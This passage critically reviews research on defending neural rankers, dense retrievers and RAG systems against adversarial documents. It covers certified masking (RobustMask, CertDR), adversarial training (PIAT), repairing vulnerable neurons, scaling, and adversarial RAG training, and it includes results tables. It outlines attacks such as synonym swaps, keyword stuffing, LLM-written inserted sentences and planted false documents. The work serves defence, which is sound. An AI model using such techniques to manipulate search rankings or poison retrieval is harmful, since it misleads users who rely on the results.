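For the 58-word passage with six visible words, the extra factor makes the bound about 40 million times too small. Nearly every list would pass a test with that bound, but Jiawei Liu and colleagues report certifying the top ten for only 58% of queries, so their code probably calculates something other than the published formula. A second problem is that β in their theorem depends on the altered document, which the defender has not seen. The published algorithm estimates β from the original document instead. Setting β to 1 would be safe but would certify fewer lists. RobustMask's certified percentages are not guarantees until someone corrects the proof and checks the code against it.

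The paper's two main comparisons with CertDR are also unsound. The first compares the 58% with CertDR's 9.5%, but CertDR allows the attacker to swap every word for a synonym, while RobustMask limits the number of words and not the choice of replacements. The second compares a PRADA success rate of 16.7% with CertDR's 57.4%. The 57.4% comes from 30 certified queries, and the 16.7% matches none of the PRADA results in the paper's tables.

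Those tables do give good evidence that masking helps in practice, whatever the state of the proof. The researchers attacked BERT on a smaller set of queries, with these success rates in the top-ten test:

| Defence | Keyword stuffing | PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial training | 57.1% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 64.3% | 38.1% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 33.3% |
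| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 11.9% | 23.8% |

Adversarial training, which here means training on examples from a different attack, defended against PRADA better than RobustMask except at the heaviest masking. Against keyword stuffing, it did much worse than RobustMask with heavy masking. The keyword-stuffing result is purely experimental, since the theorem covers only replaced words. The researchers inserted keywords at the start of a text and cut the same number of words from the end. This shifts every remaining word, so nearly all positions count as changed.

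RobustMask also reduces ranking quality less than CertDR does. On MS MARCO passages, hiding 60% of the words lowered MRR@10 from 34.3 to 34.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), while CertDR lowered it to 31.9. The researchers give MS MARCO scores only for 30% and 60% masking, but the defence worked best at 90%.

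## Experiments with defences and more robust training

CertDR is the group's only defence that offers a proof of robustness; the others aim to make attacks fail more often. These start from adversarial training on altered documents, which usually makes a model rank ordinary documents less accurately. The group developed perturbation-invariant adversarial training (PIAT), presented at the AAAI conference in 2024, to try to avoid this loss of accuracy.

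### Perturbation-invariant adversarial training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, split a ranking model's error under attack into two parts:

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of unaltered documents that the model puts in the wrong position. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it puts in the right position but that an attacker could lift by at least one place. As in PRADA, the attacker may only swap a limited number of words for synonyms. A model can have a low natural error and a high boundary error if it ranks documents correctly but gives neighbouring documents such close scores that one synonym reverses their order.

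Training a model to reduce R_bdy directly would require knowing the correct position of every document, which search datasets rarely provide. The researchers prove that R_bdy is never larger than the share of documents whose position some permitted alteration can change. They can estimate that share without relevance labels by comparing the model's rankings before and after an attack.

They also claim that this bound exceeds R_bdy by no more than the natural error, but the proof fails. Suppose a model ranks three documents perfectly, and the only alteration that has any effect moves the second one to third place. Both errors are then zero, but the bound is 1/3. The mistake doesn't affect the bound itself or the experiments.

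The training objective is

L = λ L_nat + (1 − λ) L_adv

where L_nat is low when the model scores the known relevant passage above the others, and L_adv is low when the ranking stays the same after altered documents replace some of the originals. The researchers set λ to 0.5. They tried three ways of measuring the change in ranking, and the two that compare the whole order of the list worked best.

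To make the altered documents, they ran PRADA on ten passages for each of 100,000 training queries. They then attacked nine passages for each of 1,000 other queries. These are the results for BERT on MS MARCO passages:

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 92.1% |
| Data augmentation | 0.371 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.374 | 55.1% |
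| PIAT | 0.389 | 36.1% |

PIAT was the most robust and did not reduce clean performance. But it was trained and tested on the same kind of alteration, produced by PRADA. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the time it takes to make the training examples.

### Repairing 128 neurons

The group's newest defence for ranking models needs far fewer examples. In *Stop Hardening Everything*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a small set of neurons causes most of a model's vulnerability, so a defender can repair only those. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a Transformer layer. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function.

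The researchers first use a known attack to make 500 pairs of original and altered documents. They run both versions through the model and record how much each neuron's output changes. They multiply that change by how strongly the neuron influences the ranking loss, then average over the pairs to get a vulnerability score V_n for each neuron n.

Taking the 128 highest scores could select many neurons that fail on the same documents. The researchers therefore choose one neuron at a time, always the one with the largest value of

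λ V_n − (1 − λ) max Sim(u_n, u_m)

where the maximum runs over the neurons m already chosen. The list u_n records how much neuron n changed on each of the 500 pairs, and Sim is the cosine similarity between two such lists. In words, the rule looks for a neuron that is highly vulnerable but fails differently from every neuron chosen so far. The researchers set λ to 0.7.

As an invented example, suppose neuron B has a score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to a neuron already on the list, while neuron C has a score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. B's value is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.29 and C's is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36, so C goes on the list despite its lower score. The paper does not give the typical size of V_n, so it is unclear how much λ = 0.7 favours vulnerability in practice.

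The repair changes only the weights of the 128 chosen neurons. Gradient descent adjusts these weights until each neuron responds to an altered document much as it does to the original.

The idea has a precedent in image recognition. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much each neuron's output changes between ordinary and altered images, and made classifiers more robust by stabilising the most sensitive neurons. The 2026 comparison includes their method, Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing (SNS).

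The main test used monoBERT, a BERT ranking model, on MS MARCO passages. The researchers built each defence with examples from the group's multi-granular attack, then tested it against that attack and an unseen one, in which a language model writes sentences to add to the document. MRR is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Defence | Clean MRR@10 | Success of the attack used to build it | Success of the unseen attack |
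|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| CertDR | 32.1 | 59.2% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 37.5 | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| PIAT | 38.6 | 48.3% | 59.1% |
| SNS | 37.2 | 43.2% | 54.7% |
| Neuron repair | 38.8 | 39.2% | 47.6% |

PIAT does worse here than in its own paper, where 36.1% of attacks succeeded, but the attack here is stronger than PRADA. PIAT still beats ordinary adversarial training in every column. Neuron repair does better than PIAT, though nearly half of the unseen attacks succeed against it.

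The MRR with nine altered passages in each list measures the harm better than the success rate does. Under the unseen attack, the undefended model's MRR fell from 38.3 to 28.5, while the repaired model's fell from 38.8 to 35.1. The repair therefore prevented more than half of the damage to the ranking of relevant passages.

The small gain in clean performance did not appear in every test. When the researchers built the defence from the language-model attack instead, the clean MRR of another ranking model, monoT5, fell from 85.1 to 82.7 on the TREC 2019 queries.

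The comparison between seen and unseen attacks also has an unexplained problem. Whether an attack counts as seen or unseen should make no difference to a model with no defence. Yet on the TREC queries, undefended monoBERT had an MRR of 63.8 under the multi-granular attack in the seen test and 58.3 in the unseen one. The same pattern appears for both attacks, both models and both sets of queries. Something else must differ between the two tests, so the gap between them does not reliably measure how well a defence generalises. Comparisons between defences within one column are more reliable.

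### How far the claims for neuron repair hold

Liu and colleagues' method avoids retraining the whole model. They call it "training-free", but it uses attack examples and gradient updates, as training does.

They also put the 128 neurons at under 0.01% of the model's parameters, which is true only if each neuron counts as one parameter. In BERT-base, each neuron has 768 input weights and one other adjustable number, so 128 neurons have about 98,000 of the model's 110 million parameters. That share is still tiny, at about 0.09%, and it would be about 0.04% in the larger standard version of BERT.

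The repair took 0.4 hours, compared with 2 hours for CertDR and 15 for PIAT. These times come from the test that used examples from the language-model attack, not the test in the table above. PIAT also used a million examples, while the repair used 500, and the researchers did not test PIAT with fewer.

The evidence that a few neurons cause most of the vulnerability is weaker. Switching off the chosen neurons cut the success rate of the language-model attack from 97.4% to 46.9%, so they clearly matter to it. Repairing them instead cut it to 41.8%. But the researchers did not repair 128 random neurons for comparison, so it is hard to know how special the chosen ones are. The rule for choosing neurons that fail in different ways also adds little, since choosing them by highest score alone gave 43.6%, 1.8 points worse.

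The study's biggest gap is that it tests no attacker who adapts to the repair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other weak points may appear, and an attacker could look for them by training a new surrogate on the repaired model's rankings. They also do not say whether they made new altered documents for each defended model. If they reused documents made against the undefended model, the results show only how well those old attacks work on the defended models. Jiawei Liu and colleagues, who developed RobustMask, argue that defences without a proof often fail against new or adaptive attackers. They have a rival method to promote, but the repair study gives no evidence against their claim.

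### Larger dense retrievers and more training data

Making a model bigger or training it on more data might also make it more robust. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) tested this on retrievers with 0.5 million to 87 million parameters, not counting the table of word vectors. The training data ranged from 30,000 to 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages, in English and Chinese.

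They measured effectiveness on the kind of data each model had trained on. For robustness, they used datasets from other fields and passages altered with PRADA. To all of these results they fitted curves of the form

loss = (M / N)^μ + δ

where N is the number of parameters and M, μ and δ are constants estimated from the results. A larger μ means that the first term shrinks faster as the model grows, and δ is the loss that remains however large the model is. A similar formula describes the effect of more data.

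The curves fitted the results well for effectiveness and unfamiliar data. On passages altered by PRADA, the results of normally trained models were too erratic to fit. After adversarial training with PIAT, the results followed the curves closely for data size (R² = 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit) and more loosely for model size (R² = 0.908). Developers therefore cannot assume that a bigger retriever will resist attacks predictably unless it has been trained on attacks.

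The researchers conclude that robustness depends more on the amount of data and effectiveness more on model size. That may be true of unfamiliar data, but their results for attacks are, if anything, the reverse. After adversarial training, the exponent for model size was 1.14 for robustness to attack and 0.87 for effectiveness. The exponent for data size was 0.80 for robustness and 0.87 for effectiveness.

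They also estimate that improving both qualities by 10% over a leading retriever with 7 billion parameters would take 175 billion parameters and ten times the training data. This estimate extends the curves to a model about 2,000 times larger than any they tested, so it deserves little weight.

Because scaling up looks expensive, the researchers recommend changing how the retriever is trained. They compared four methods with the same model and data size. PIAT gave dense retrievers the best robustness but poor effectiveness, although it had avoided this trade-off in ranking models. One possible reason is that altered examples replaced a quarter or half of the ordinary training data.

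From these results they estimated the Pareto frontier, the set of best available compromises, where a model can gain robustness only by losing effectiveness. Their proposal, Pareto training, minimises

ω × (robustness loss) + (1 − ω) × (effectiveness loss)

and adjusts ω at every step. If the effectiveness loss becomes too large relative to the robustness loss, ω falls and effectiveness gets more weight. The target ratio comes from the estimated frontier, so a developer has to train a range of models before using the method.

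Liu and colleagues report that Pareto training makes scaling as much as 2.5 times more efficient than standard training, based on the fitted curves at a budget of $5,000. Standard training includes no altered passages, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of adjusting ω from that of adversarial training. The researchers leave retrievers built on large language models, which are now common, to future work.

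### Training retrieval-augmented generation

In a RAG system, training can involve both the retriever and the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compete to Complete*, set the two against each other in a method called CARL. The retriever supplies misleading documents along with the relevant one, and the generator learns to pick out the relevant one. The objective is

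min over the retriever, max over the generator, of the average of log P(d | q, D)

where P is the probability that the generator picks the relevant document d for question q from the set D, which contains d and the misleading documents. The retriever tries to lower this probability and the generator tries to raise it. The two take turns to train for 7 to 11 rounds, and the system recomputes the vectors of its Wikipedia passages in every round. Training took 6.8 hours on average, against 1.2 for ATLAS, an earlier method that trains both parts together.

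The researchers used Qwen2-7B as the generator and tested CARL on seven benchmarks. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on Wizard of Wikipedia, where they measure word overlap with a reference reply.

| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary RAG | Best rival | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answering questions | 44.2 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| HotpotQA | Answering questions | 43.0 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
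| TriviaQA | Answering questions | 67.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| FEVER | Checking claims | 73.3 | 86.9 | 84.9 |
| T-REx | Filling in facts | 76.6 | 88.9 | 80.7 |
| zsRE | Filling in facts | 72.3 | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Conversation | 26.1 | 28.0 | 29.1 |

CARL came first on four of the seven and had the highest average, 64.7, of any system with results on all seven. RAAT, which trains language models to cope with irrelevant or false passages, averaged 62.0, and ATLAS averaged 61.6.

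None of these tests involved poisoning the collection with planted documents, as the group's ReGENT and false-reasoning studies did, so the results are evidence of better answers from ordinary documents, not of resistance to attack. One of the paper's examples gives some cause for concern. When asked in which sitcom Penelope Wilton played Richard Briers's wife, CARL answered *The Good Life* instead of the correct *Ever Decreasing Circles*. The researchers blame a generated document that was on topic but false, the kind of document an attacker would write.

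It is also unclear how difficult the misleading documents were. Liu and colleagues describe them as challenging, but in their step-by-step account the generator trains on the documents least similar to the question. In a collection covering all of Wikipedia, the least similar documents would be about unrelated subjects and easy to dismiss.

Better use of documents does not explain all of the improvement. On Natural Questions, the trained generator answered 33.9% of questions correctly with no documents, up from 22.1% before training. Ordinary training on question answering might have produced some of that gain, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not isolated the effect of competition.

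A RAG system can also decline to answer when its answer is uncertain. In *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT each trivia question again while challenging the quality of the retrieved passages or its use of them. They discarded most of the answers that changed, which cut the share of wrong answers from 29% to 15% but left a third of the questions unanswered.
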